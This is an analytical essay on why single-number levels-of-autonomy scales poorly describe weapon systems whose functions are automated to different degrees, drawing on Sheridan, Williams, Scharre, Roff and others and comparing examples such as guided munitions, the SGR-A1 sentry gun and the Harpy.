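# Criticisms of levels-of-autonomy scales for weapon systems, and why some supporters gave them up

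## What a level of autonomy is, and why armed forces wanted such scales

A level of autonomy is one grade on an ordered scale that runs from full human control to full machine control. Engineers drew up an early and influential scale in the 1970s for undersea machines. By the early 2000s military laboratories and defence companies had written their own, mostly for unmanned vehicles, and people then began using the same terms in arguments about weapons. Armed forces hoped the scales would give them a short answer to two questions: how autonomous a system was, and whether the programme paying for it was making progress. Critics object that a weapon does several things at once and designers can automate each to a different degree, so a single grade misdescribes weapons that armed forces already own. Some people who once worked with levels came to agree and gave them up, while others still defend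 them.

A function, in this debate, is one task that a weapon system performs, such as moving, navigating, selecting a target or firing. Roughly, a machine has autonomy in a function when it performs that function without a person directing it, but attempts at a stricter definition have had little success. *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003) reports on a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in July 2003 for the Pentagon, the armed services and several civilian departments. Participants proposed defining autonomy as free will, as a system's own ability to achieve its goals, or as the ability to observe, orient, decide and act without human help. The last definition borrows the OODA loop, the American air force officer John Boyd's division of a decision into those four stages.

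Another group of experts, asked a similar question in a multinational study of 2013–14, reached no consensus either. Andrew Williams describes that study in his chapter of *Autonomous Systems* (Williams and Scharre, 2015), a book from NATO's transformation command for defence policymakers. He thinks part of the trouble is that people treat autonomy as a property, like colour or mass, when it is a relation between a machine and conditions outside it. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two everyday senses of the word, and a machine can have plenty of autonomy in one sense and almost none in the other. Self-sufficiency is the ability to work without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans a room by itself. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and a Mars rover has little of it if NASA engineers dictate its every move.

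"System" is also ambiguous, because its boundary can be drawn in different places. Williams lists systems nested inside one another, from a microchip through the flight controls and the aircraft to the aircraft with its ground station, and so on up to a nation's defences. The Predator drone carries nobody but has a large ground crew, so he calls the platform unmanned and the system manned. A weapon system is a weapon together with the equipment and people it needs to work. The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon system is one that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. For Williams, a level of autonomy describes how far control has passed from one part of a system, such as the people at a ground station, to another, such as the aircraft.

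### What the scales were for

Williams says a key reason for the scales was to track technology programmes, because defence leaders and designers wanted to know whether they had met their goals for making systems more autonomous. Such goals were explicit in *Autonomous Operations*, an Office of Naval Research fact sheet from the early 2000s, which advertises technologies to increase the autonomy of the US Navy's uninhabited vehicles. In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2002), Bruce Clough, an engineer at the Air Force Research Laboratory, laid out a path along which the human would change from pilot to operator and then to supervisor.

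The armed forces also wanted autonomy scales to help them buy equipment. The US Army told the 2003 workshop that its Future Combat Systems programme could not specify its requirements for unmanned systems without definitions of autonomy levels, and it wanted a first version by that October. Government officials also needed a way to measure the autonomy that contractors offered in their proposals. Five bodies, including the Air Force laboratory and the Army Science Board, had already written their own descriptions, so the participants were partly trying to stop each organisation from using its own terms.

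Huang and colleagues describe a plan for two products for different readers, a detailed specification for engineers and contract evaluators and a short set of numbered grades for commanders, programme managers and soldiers. A year later, Huang, Messina and colleagues (2004) wrote in *Autonomy Measures for Robots* that a general deciding whether to deploy unmanned scout vehicles may want only a number from 1 to 10, while a test engineer has to know which environments and missions the vehicle must cope with. Demand for such scales has continued since those programmes. In October 2024, Frizell and Weir's *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* still considered how one might define levels for highly autonomous vessels, mainly for defence.

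### The main single-number scales

Writers usually trace the idea of levels of autonomy to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on how people control undersea vehicles, and especially their mechanical arms and sensors, from a distance. The two engineers did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such work. They used levels to describe arrangements in which a computer takes over part of a job and a person keeps the rest.

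The ten lines that people now quote are a later condensation. According to Johnson and colleagues, the original table ran to three pages. It set the human's functions beside the computer's, with arrows showing which steps depended on which, and divided the work into elements such as requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. A footnote allowed for other combinations. The title limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step", or one decision, whereas a vehicle on a mission makes many. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) stays close to that older usage, using "level of automation" to mean the balance of human and computer control over a given task.

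Shortening the list also changed some of its content. At level 6 of the 1978 table, as Johnson and colleagues excerpt it, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list allows only "a restricted time to veto". The difference may be small for an undersea arm, but for a weapon it could determine whether the veto is useful. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the published levels.

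Three military scales also gave the whole machine a single number. The Office of Naval Research used six steps, and Clough used eleven, numbered from 0, for unmanned aircraft. In 2004 a study group of the NATO Industrial Advisory Group, which was asking companies how much autonomy they could safely achieve, settled on four. The table follows the wording in Williams and Scharre, with Sheridan's steps shortened. Its rows are matched only by number, so steps in the same row do not necessarily mean the same thing.

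| Level | Sheridan's ten (condensed) | Office of Naval Research's six | Clough's eleven | NATO industrial group's four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | Remotely piloted vehicle | – |
| 1 | Human does it all | Human operated | Execute pre-planned mission | Remotely controlled |
| 2 | Computer offers all the options | Human assisted | Changeable mission | Automated |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Human delegated | Robust response to real-time faults/events | Autonomous, non-learning |
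| 4 | Suggests one | Human supervised | Fault/event adaptive vehicle | Autonomous, learning |
| 5 | Executes it if the human approves | Mixed initiative | Real-time multi-vehicle coordination | – |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto | Fully autonomous | Real-time multi-vehicle cooperation | – |
| 7 | Acts, then must inform the human | – | Battlespace knowledge | – |
| 8 | Acts, informs the human if asked | – | Battlespace cognizance | – |
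| 9 | Acts, informs the human if it so decides | – | Battlespace swarm cognizance | – |
| 10 | Decides everything, ignores the human | – | Fully autonomous | – |

The Navy's label "human assisted" covers devices that add to what a person is doing and cannot act alone, such as a car's automatic transmission or anti-skid brakes. "Human delegated" covers limited jobs that a person switches on and off, such as automatic flight or engine control. A "human supervised" system does a wide range of things under general direction, but it cannot start anything outside its current task. Its supervisor must be able to understand and redirect it. In a "mixed initiative" system, either the person or the system can start something. A fully autonomous system needs no human intervention in any activity its makers designed it for, under any conditions they planned for.

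The lower levels of Clough's scale describe how well an aircraft copes on its own. At level 1 it flies the mission loaded before take-off, and by level 4 it can adapt to faults and events. From level 5 the scale deals with groups of aircraft, and then with how much of the battle the aircraft can interpret. Williams points out that the higher levels may bring dangers of their own. An aircraft at level 7 works partly from predictions about where friends and enemies will be, and a wrong prediction could lead it to attack its own side.

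The NATO group defined its levels by where a machine's behaviour comes from. At level 1 it comes from the operator, and at level 2 from fixed, pre-programmed responses. At level 3 a fixed set of rules lets the machine pursue a goal. At level 4 the machine can modify those rules to perform better, within an outer set of rules it cannot change. The group placed nearly all the unmanned aircraft of its day at level 1 or 2. It also held that autonomy changes how the human interacts with the machine but does not remove the human.

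### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate about weapons mostly uses a shorter version with three categories. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each attack, on the loop when a person can only veto it, and out of the loop when nobody is involved after activation. Engineers use the same terms for vehicles that carry no weapons. In *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2024) number the categories 1 to 3: human control, autonomous action under human monitoring, and autonomous action without a human. The paper finds them too general to apply easily to systems with many technical elements.

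The three categories correspond roughly to Sheridan's ten levels. At levels 1 to 5 the human is in the loop, because nothing happens unless a person does or approves it. At level 6 the human is on the loop, with a limited time to veto the computer's action. From level 7 upwards the human is out of the loop. The computer acts first, and the levels differ only in what it reports to the human afterwards. Much of the argument over supervised weapons rests on the middle category, which covers only level 6.

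Military usage is looser than these definitions. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes planned uncrewed aircraft that will fly as teammates of crewed ones, with humans "on the loop", whereas the crews of today's remotely piloted aircraft are "in the loop". It also says that human flight leads or mission commanders must verify and consent to any use of weapons. Under the weapons definition, that puts a human in the loop, so the magazine seems to be using "on the loop" to describe how the aircraft are flown.

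### What the numbers measure

In the table, "fully autonomous" is a 6 in one column and a 10 in another. Converting between the scales would not help, because they measure different things. Sheridan's levels depend on who decides and what the other party is told. Clough's depend mainly on what the aircraft can do, and they rise when several aircraft work together, so a single aircraft has no obvious place above level 4, however capable it is. The NATO group's levels depend on whether behaviour is fixed or learned.

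The loop categories and the NATO group's scale can rank two weapons in opposite orders, because the loop categories measure human involvement and the NATO group's scale measures the machine's sophistication. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) sorts autonomous vehicles into scripted, supervised and intelligent ones. It gives smart bombs as an example of the scripted kind, since they follow a plan made beforehand and no human interacts with them after release. Taken literally, the loop categories put such a bomb out of the loop, at the far end of the scale, though one could fairly object that a person had already chosen the target. On the NATO group's scale, its pre-programmed behaviour makes it a 2, one step above remote control. A drone that improves its own rules for recognising tanks but holds fire until an officer approves each shot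 has a human in the loop, yet it scores the maximum of 4 on the NATO group's scale and a 5 out of 10 on Sheridan's.

Participants in the 2003 workshop had seen a version of this problem. They agreed that a washing machine should not be rated as highly autonomous, so they wanted a system's level to reflect the complexity of its task and its ability to adapt to its environment. A washing machine arguably meets the Navy's definition of level 6, which requires only that a system do what its makers designed it to do.

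Even within one column, the levels are ordered but not evenly spaced. As Williams says, the gap between levels 1 and 2 cannot be compared with the gap between 7 and 8, and level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3. The levels could just as well be labelled 1, 2, 5 and 40, since any set of rising numbers would carry the same information. This matters for tracking progress, the purpose that came first. If one programme moves from level 2 to level 4 and another from level 6 to level 7, the scale can show that both have advanced, but not that the first has advanced further, let alone twice as far.

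Some participants in the NIST workshop raised this objection at the time, fearing that numbers would suggest equal increases in capability. They preferred named modes of operation, as in an existing Pentagon plan for ground robots. Others answered that soldiers relate better to numbers, and the group agreed on a simple scale from 0 or 1 up to 10.

Johnson and colleagues doubt even the order of the levels. Sheridan's list places a computer that finds the options low because finding options seems a lesser job than choosing among them. But if the computer filters the options and the human has no other way of learning what they are, it is not obvious which has more power, and the level number does not settle the question. An officer who picks one target from a machine's shortlist of three formally makes the choice, but the machine has already ruled out every other target. The doubt seems well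 founded for the lower levels. It has less force at level 5 and above, where the order is hard to dispute because it depends on whether a human can stop the action before it happens.

### Williams's three kinds of scale

Williams divides the scales into three kinds. Linear scales, like the four in the table, give a system a single grade. Multi-dimensional scales grade several functions separately, often the four stages of the OODA loop. Clough also made a version of his scale in this form. Contextual scales grade a system against conditions outside it. The chief example is the framework that grew out of the NIST workshops. It is based on the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the system's interaction with humans.

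He grants linear scales two advantages. They give policymakers a reasonable grasp of autonomy and of how people and machines share work, and they are simple to write into policy, law and regulation. People who draft rules can do more with six named steps than with a long engineering specification. He weighs these advantages against complaints that linear scales have no empirical basis, are ambiguous and so hard to use in engineering, and do not refer to specific functions of a system. In 2012, before he wrote, a Pentagon advisory panel had recommended that the Defense Department replace levels altogether.

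## Why one level cannot describe a weapon whose functions differ

The central objection to levels grows out of one of Williams's complaints about linear scales, that they do not refer to specific functions of a system. As an argument with numbered premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. A weapon system performs several functions, and designers can automate each one to a different degree.
2. Armed forces already own pairs of weapons in which one is more automated in some function and the other is more automated in a different function.
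3. A scale of levels puts all systems in a single order, so that of any two systems either one has the higher level or both have the same.
4. For such a pair, the facts about who performs each function do not settle the order. Someone also has to decide how much each function counts.
5. The single-number scales contain no rule for how much each function counts.
6. Therefore the level of such a weapon depends on an unstated judgement, and a reader cannot work out from the level what the weapon does by itself.

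One machine can perform some functions autonomously and leave others to a person. In his book with Williams, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons, gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger still picks the destination. Some crewed military aircraft have a system that takes the controls if a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. It had its first "save" over Syria in February 2015. That function is clearly autonomous, but it would be odd to call the whole aircraft autonomous.

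A defender of levels could stop claiming that they form a single ranking and treat each level as a loose label. That would give up much of their usefulness, because nobody can track a programme or compare contractors' proposals without a ranking. The objection doesn't apply to Sheridan and Verplank's original table, which graded single decisions rather than whole weapons.

So the argument mostly depends on whether weapons with crossed strengths exist, and on whether the facts about them really leave the order open.

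### A guided munition and a sentry gun

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, name at least four functions of a weapon system: mobility (moving itself), navigation (finding its way), targeting (choosing what to hit) and trigger (roughly, firing). They credit the list to Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, who had compared it to a menu in *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?*, a 2015 post on the blog Duck of Minerva.

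One of Firlej and Taeihagh's two examples is a precision-guided munition, such as a bomb that steers itself to a set of coordinates or to a spot that someone has marked with a laser. It moves, navigates and triggers itself, but people have picked its target. The other is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung developed for South Korea's border with the North. It picks out intruders with motion detectors, so Firlej and Taeihagh count its targeting as autonomous, but not its movement, navigation or triggering.

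A weapon's function profile lists separate grades for mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger, in that order. Each grade is 1 if the machine performs the function and 0 if a human does. The munition's profile is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the sentry gun's is (0, 0, 1, 0), so they differ on every function. Turning a profile into a single grade requires a rule, and four simple rules give three different answers.

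| Rule for the overall grade | Munition (1, 1, 0, 1) | SGR-A1 (0, 0, 1, 0) | More autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four functions | 0.75 | 0.25 | Munition |
| Targeting alone | 0 | 1 | SGR-A1 |
| Highest grade on any function | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Lowest grade on any function | 0 | 0 | Tie |

Using the highest grade makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the machine does anything unaided, but that rule would also give a car with anti-lock brakes the top grade for autonomy. The lowest grade suits someone who calls a machine "autonomous" only if it does everything itself, which excludes both of these weapons.

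The average depends on how finely one divides the functions, although it looks more neutral than the other rules. Scharre lists several smaller tasks within an attack, including acquiring, tracking, identifying and prioritising targets. If one replaces the single targeting function with those four and credits the sentry gun with all of them, the gun has four functions out of seven and the munition has three. Their order reverses, although neither weapon has changed.

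If targeting has a weight of w and the other three functions share the remaining 1 − w, the munition scores 1 − w and the sentry gun scores w. The munition therefore scores higher when w is less than half, and the gun does when it is more. The value of w depends on why somebody wants the grade, so information about the hardware cannot determine it.

One weapon is more autonomous than another, without further assumptions, only if it is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. A munition that also picked its own targets, with the profile (1, 1, 1, 1), would outrank the ordinary one under any weights that give every function some importance. But if each weapon leads on some function, anyone can rank either one first by giving enough weight to a function where it leads, so "more autonomous" has no clear meaning for that pair until someone chooses weights.

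Four yes-or-no functions allow 16 profiles, which make 120 pairs. In 65 of those pairs, one profile is at least as high as the other on every function. The remaining 55 can be ranked only by giving the functions weights. Finer grading increases the share of pairs that need weights. With three grades for each function, such as in, on and out of the loop, it rises to 2,025 of 3,240 pairs, or five in every eight.

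These are counts of possible profiles, and real weapons may cluster in a few of them. If designers usually automated all four functions together, a single level would be a decent summary and the objection would matter much less in practice. Two hand-picked weapons are not enough to rule that out. Scharre's account of defensive weapons is better evidence because it covers a whole class. He says that at least 30 nations had, or were developing, systems that shoot down incoming rockets, missiles or shells under human supervision, because an attack can arrive too fast for people to respond adequately. Some of these systems protect ground vehicles. The crew drives the vehicle while the machine picks out the threat and fires at it, so the vehicle's profile is about (0, 0, 1, 1). That profile and the munition's are each higher than the other on at least one function. Mixed profiles therefore seem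 fairly ordinary, although this evidence doesn't show how common they are across all weapons.

### How firm the scores are

The scores are less certain than the arithmetic done with them, because reports conflict on whether the SGR-A1 can fire unaided. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reviews those reports. In 2007 the leader of the Samsung team that built the gun said that a human, not the robot, should make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make it. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research also said the gun had an autonomous mode. Samsung Techwin denied this, and a company spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Velez-Green does not think the reports settle the question. He adds that neither the company nor South Korea could admit to such a mode if it existed,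 so their denials may be weak evidence.

If the gun can fire by itself, its profile becomes (0, 0, 1, 1). Its average rises to 0.5, still below the munition's 0.75, and the other three rules give the same results as before. The objection to levels therefore holds whoever is right about the gun, but this one disputed function determines whether the gun is classed as "in the loop" or "on the loop".

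The sentry gun also scores 0 for functions it lacks. Roff describes it as incapable of mobility or navigation because it sits on a defensive perimeter. A 0 is supposed to mean that a human performs the function, but nobody moves or navigates the gun. Excluding those functions, its average is 0.5 on Samsung's account. If the gun can fire unaided, its average is 1, which is higher than the munition's.

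The munition's own scores are also debatable. Roff says that such munitions navigate autonomously only in some cases, as do Firlej and Taeihagh. A munition that does not would score (1, 0, 0, 1), an average of 0.5. The trigger function is harder to score because Roff does not define it. Aircrew normally decide when to release a bomb, so its autonomous "trigger" is presumably the mechanism that detonates it. For a sentry gun, the word means opening fire. Scharre lists the timing of release and detonation as separate functions. If "trigger" means the decision to release, the munition's last 1 should be a 0.

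These uncertainties show that a function profile is already partly an interpretation. They don't justify using a single level instead, because a single level has the same uncertainties and doesn't show them.

### The Harpy

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area looking for something to attack. It searches for enemy radars and destroys one that meets its target parameters by flying into it. Scharre treats it as one of a few exceptions to the general pattern in which humans pick the specific targets. Turkey, South Korea, China and India have bought it.

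This sort of weapon is also technically simple. In her Duck of Minerva post, Roff calls its software relatively "stupid" by the standards of artificial intelligence, because it only takes sensor input and searches for a match.

On the NATO industrial group's scale, the Harpy is probably a 2 out of 4, because its behaviour consists of fixed, pre-programmed responses. One could argue for a 3, since it pursues a goal under a fixed set of rules, but not for a 4, because it does not modify those rules. In the loop categories, however, the human is out of the loop, the most autonomous category, unless an operator can call the weapon off in time, because nobody approves the attack on a particular radar. A ban on weapons above level 2 of the NATO group's scale would therefore probably allow the Harpy, but a requirement for a human on the loop would prohibit it.

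One can reply that a person chose the smart bomb's target before release. That reply is weaker for the Harpy, because the person chose only a kind of target and the rough area to search.

People disagree about whether the Harpy is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has decided on, and an autonomous weapon as one that attacks targets without such a decision. Scharre says that the Harpy selects specific targets on its own, which makes it autonomous under these definitions. Roff reports that people still considered it semi-autonomous because a human had selected "a hostile radar emitter" as the target beforehand. She finds this reasoning dangerous. If choosing a type of target is enough, then perhaps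 choosing the data that a learning weapon trains on is enough too, and armed forces could call almost anything semi-autonomous.

Gubrud (2015) points out that the 2012 US directive required special certification from officials for autonomous weapons that can kill, but not for semi-autonomous ones. Scoring the Harpy's targeting as 1 or 0 could therefore determine whether a weapon like it went through an extra review, and informed people could defend either score.

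### Three dimensions under one word

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) distinguishes three things called autonomy: the command-and-control relationship between human and machine, the sophistication of the machine's decision-making, and the type of decision or function the machine takes over. Scharre also explains them in his chapter of the NATO book. He considers the three independent. The Harpy, for example, is simple yet acts alone. Scharre thinks people confuse themselves by using one word for all three.

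Comparing machines that differ in only one respect makes the distinction clearer. Samsung's description of its sentry gun and other reports agree on the sensors and the task, but in one account the gun waits for a person's permission and in the other it does not, so only the command relationship differs. An old mechanical thermostat and a modern one that learns its owner's habits both control the temperature of a house without supervision, but they differ in sophistication. Scharre compares a mine with a toaster. Both work by very simple mechanical switches and leave the human out of the loop once someone has set them going, but they differ in task and therefore in risk.

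Because of cases like these, he thinks the search for one framework of levels is futile. A machine can reason in more sophisticated ways without being given more tasks, and a machine with many tasks may still be closely supervised. He also calls it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous or semi-autonomous without naming the task. On this view, nobody can say when machines will reach "full autonomy", because autonomy does not increase along a single scale. He suggests asking instead which tasks the person does, which the machine does, and how the two are related in each. The term "autonomous" would then describe particular functions of a weapon rather than the whole weapon. He compares autonomy to propulsion or communications, which every aircraft has in some form but nobody treats as its defining feature.

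The profiles of 1s and 0s recorded the type of function and, crudely, the command relationship, but not sophistication. That is why the Harpy can score 1 on mobility, navigation and trigger, and arguably on targeting, and still look primitive to a computer scientist. A single scale covering all three dimensions would have to weigh sophistication against independence, as well as moving against shooting.

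Two reservations about this argument seem fair. First, the third dimension is not really an axis like the other two. Supervision runs from more to less, and so does sophistication, at least roughly, but steering, targeting and firing have no natural order unless somebody ranks them by risk or difficulty. Second, the three dimensions can vary independently, but they may not do so in practice. If designers tend to give harder tasks to more sophisticated machines and then supervise those machines less, the dimensions would often rise together, and a single grade would mislead less often than the mine and the toaster suggest.

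SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also treats autonomy as a three-dimensional concept in *Mapping development autonomy in weapon systems*. CNAS, the US think tank that published Scharre and Horowitz's paper, reported in 2021 that several scholars wanted international talks to work towards "function-based understandings of autonomy".

### Where the system ends

People may not agree on what they are grading when they assign a level of autonomy to an uncrewed aircraft, because the aircraft belongs to a larger system that includes many people. In his own chapter, Williams therefore thinks that no defence system could be fully autonomous in the strict sense. Such a system would have to be in complete control of itself, but some human control generally surrounds defence systems.

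The same aircraft can receive very different grades depending on what is counted as part of the system. An aircraft might fly and navigate by itself while a crew on the ground picks the targets and fires the weapons. Taken alone, the aircraft performs two of the functions in question, both by machine, so its average is 1. If the system includes the ground station, it performs four functions, two of them by machine, and the average is 0.5. If it also includes a headquarters where people plan the mission and approve the list of targets, the machine performs two of six functions, and the average falls to about 0.33.

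Who does the sentry gun's targeting also depends on what counts as part of the system. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human in the demilitarised zone as an enemy. When it picks out an intruder, it applies a decision that people made long before, about a place where they expected no civilians. The machine does the targeting if the system is only the gun, but people did an important part of it if the system includes the engineers and the commanders who decided where to put the gun. Scharre similarly argues that autonomous weapons in general move control over specific targets from the soldier to the engineers and testers who set the criteria in advance.

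Firlej and Taeihagh call this earlier influence indirect control, or control by design, and separate it from the direct control of a person who operates the machine or can override it. A grade that records only who acts at the moment of attack leaves out indirect control. Critics of autonomous weapons might defend that omission because an engineer in an office cannot see who is walking towards the gun. Their argument would be about which kind of control matters, and people who agree on every fact about the weapon could still disagree about that.

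Williams proposes stating the system's boundary and naming the functions that are autonomous. In one of his examples, a reconnaissance system has autonomous flight, target selection and data processing, and he notes that whether the plane has a crew is irrelevant. Another example is a machine for disarming improvised bombs, which is autonomous within limits set by control-station staff who belong to a wider bomb-defence system. A third is a tiny flying sensor that searches for targets and needs no instructions after the first. He is willing to call the sensor completely autonomous because he has drawn the boundary tightly around the device.

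He would ideally drop the phrase "autonomous system", but he accepts that too many people use it. He proposes "system with autonomous functions" instead. "Autonomous system" makes autonomy sound like a property of the whole machine, when any or all of potentially millions of functions might be autonomous. He also thinks the phrase distracts from how much human control over the machine is necessary and possible, which is what matters for law, policy and engineering.

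The new phrase prevents much confusion, but it does not make systems comparable. If one ministry grades the aircraft and another grades the aircraft with its ground station, their levels should not be compared, even if both ministries state their boundaries clearly. They would first need to agree on a boundary, and a scale of levels does not supply one.

### If only targeting matters

Defenders of a single grade have a good answer to much of this. People who worry about autonomous weapons care who decides what a missile hits, and rarely whether it steers itself. If that is the concern, targeting gets all of the weight and the other functions get none. The munition scores 0, the sentry gun scores 1, and a bomb's ability to find its own way to a set of coordinates doesn't affect its score. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar view when it defines autonomous weapons by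 their "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets.

This is the best reply available, and it is largely right for arguments about the ethics of killing. Most people are arguing about machines that pick out human beings, so an average that ranks a guided bomb above such a machine does not measure what concerns them.

Anyone who replies that a weapon can be graded by its targeting alone has accepted the critics' advice to talk about functions. The grade now describes one function, even if it is still called a grade for the "system". The choice of targeting also comes from a moral concern, and people with other concerns would choose differently. An official deciding whether a drone may share the sky with airliners cares about navigation. A commander working out how many people a unit needs cares about every function that still requires a person. The armed forces wanted levels for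 practical purposes like these, and a grade for targeting alone would not serve them.

Targeting is also not a single yes-or-no matter. In *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, Roff (2016) asks what "select" and "intervention" mean in the Pentagon's definition. The meaning of "select" matters for the Harpy, because a human selects the type of target and the machine selects the individual radar. Her earlier post raises a harder case, an American anti-ship missile that can choose its own target from a group of potentially valid ships. She found it unclear how, or by whom, that decision is made.

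A 0 for targeting can also mislead when the human chooses every target only formally. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, the US delegation to the international talks on these weapons described an operator who approves a weapon's recommended strikes just by pressing a button by reflex. The delegation said that such a person would exercise little, if any, judgement.

Adding the trigger function, as the Red Cross's definition in effect does, brings back the original difficulty, now with only two functions. With targeting first and trigger second, the munition scores (0, 1) and the sentry gun, on Samsung's account, scores (1, 0). Each scores higher on one function, so again neither is more autonomous overall until someone chooses weights. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon avoids this by requiring the machine to do both. The munition fails that test, the sentry gun passes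 only if it can fire unaided, and the Harpy passes if choosing the individual radar counts as selecting a target. People can use this yes-or-no category without any scale of levels.

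## Whether grading each function separately repairs the scale

The obvious repair is to keep the levels but grade each function separately. A sentry gun would get one grade for finding intruders and another for opening fire, and nobody would have to decide which of the two mattered more. Engineers working on aircraft, spacecraft and robots had proposed several schemes of this kind by the mid-2000s. These schemes describe a machine much better than one level does. But people still tend to want a single grade, and to combine the separate grades they again have to decide how much each function matters.

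### Eight levels for each of four functions

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered designers a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Sheridan had helped write the 1978 scale for undersea machines. The model divides work into four stages: information acquisition (sensing and monitoring), information analysis (processing the data and making predictions from it), decision selection (choosing what to do) and action implementation (doing it). A designer can automate the sensing almost completely and leave the choice to a person. A higher grade is not automatically better, because the main test of a design is its effect on the people who work with it, including their workload, their grasp of the situation, and whether they lose skills or become complacent.

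Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, working at NASA's Johnson Space Center, developed a similar idea into a full table in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (2003). They were designing flight-management software for a future crewed spacecraft and needed to know how autonomous each function should be. The literature they had read was little help because it assumed that complete autonomy was the goal for every system. They sorted the software's functions into the four stages of the OODA loop and wrote a separate eight-level scale for each stage, shortened here.

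| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human alone gathers and monitors data | Human alone analyses and interprets | Human alone ranks the options | Human alone executes |
| 2 | Human leads, computer as backup | Human leads, computer as backup | Human ranks, with computer as a tool | Human leads, computer as backup |
| 3 | Computer shows all data unfiltered | Computer leads on analysis, human interprets | Both rank, human's ranking prevails | Computer executes after human approval |
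| 4 | Computer shows all data, highlights what is relevant | Computer analyses, human interprets | Both rank, computer's ranking prevails | Human has a fixed time to veto |
| 5 | Computer shows only filtered data | Computer interprets, human as backup | Computer ranks, shows all results and reasons | Human has a time to veto that varies with context |
| 6 | Computer also prioritises what it shows | Computer interprets, shows all results | Computer shows a shorter list with reasons | Computer acts, then informs human, who can override |
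| 7 | Computer shows only that the program is running | Computer shows results only in certain contexts | Computer shows a shorter list without reasons | Same, but informs human only in certain contexts |
| 8 | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer acts, human cannot intervene |

Grading the four functions separately lets a reader see where accounts of the disputed South Korean sentry gun disagree. If the gun waits for permission to shoot, as Samsung says, its grade for Act is 3. If it shoots unless someone stops it in time, the grade is 4 or 5, and if it shoots first and reports afterwards, the grade is at least 6. Its grade for Observe is the same on all three accounts, because the gun watches the ground in the same way however much control a person has over firing it.

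The table can also show when a person's approval means little. Suppose a weapon is graded 7 for Observe and 3 for Act. It needs a person's approval before every shot, but its sensors show that person only that the program is running. Unless the later stages show more, the approval is close to a formality. The loop categories would still classify this weapon as having a human in the loop. The profile shows the problem, but the scheme has no rule for how much a high Observe grade should weaken the reassurance of a low Act grade.

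### How many profiles there are

Four functions with eight levels each allow 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 profiles, since any level for one function can go with any level for the others. When Williams discusses the drawbacks of these scales, he instead defines the number of combinations as the number of ways to choose d from l × d, where d is the number of dimensions and l the number of levels. For this table, that gives 35,960 ways to choose any 4 cells out of 32.

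His formula gives too many profiles because it allows two grades for the same function. Suppose there are only two functions, Observe and Act, and two levels, low and high. The table then has four cells, and there are six ways to choose two of them. Four of the six are genuine profiles, with one grade for each function. The other two grade one function as both low and high and leave the other function without a grade. In the eight-level table, 31,864 of the 35,960 selections have this fault. Bae and colleagues, who grade groups of unmanned vehicles on five functions with three possible grades each, count correctly and get 3⁵ = 243.

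The error doesn't affect Williams's argument, which depends only on the number being large. In one respect 4,096 is too low, because Proud and colleagues assigned each function of their software to one stage of the OODA loop and graded it separately. A system can therefore have several grades in the same column. Ten functions with eight levels each would allow more than a billion profiles.

A scale can have many profiles and still be usable, just as doctors can read a patient's blood tests without a list of every possible combination of results. Ranking the profiles is harder. The 4,096 profiles make 8,386,560 pairs, and 6,711,040 of them, about four in five, can be ranked only by weighting the functions. With two grades per function, the share was a little under half. The share among real weapons could be lower or higher, because they may cluster in a small part of the table.

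### When the grades disagree

Williams accepts that scales with several dimensions are useful in engineering, for example when designers weigh the advantages and disadvantages of automating something. He objects that the grade depends heavily on how someone has divided and described the functions. Suppose someone uses Proud's table to grade software on an armoured vehicle that lists approaching drones in order of threat, and the gunner picks one to shoot at. Prioritising data belongs under Observe, where this software would get a 6. If that is all it does, the gunner decides alone and Decide gets a 1. But one could equally describe the same behaviour as ranking options, which belongs under Decide and raises that grade to at least 3.

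A handbook with worked examples could settle many such disputes by convention. That would be enough for one ministry comparing bids from contractors. It would help less in arguments between governments, because each would prefer the convention that gave its own weapons the lower grade.

Williams also finds it unclear what to do when a system has different levels in different dimensions. This seems a serious objection only for people who want an overall level. Bae and colleagues report the grades in a row without averaging them. In their example, a pilot at a ground station breaks a mission into tasks and checks which vehicles can do them. The vehicles then divide the tasks among themselves by auction and put them in order, and the pilot monitors any later reallocation. The result is A1-B1-C3-D3-E2, where each letter is a function and each number shows whether the human is in, on or out of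 the loop. The differences between the grades are useful information. Bae and colleagues conclude that engineers should work on the three functions below 3. That makes sense if the aim is more autonomous cooperation, but it would be strange to treat a low grade for firing as something to fix.

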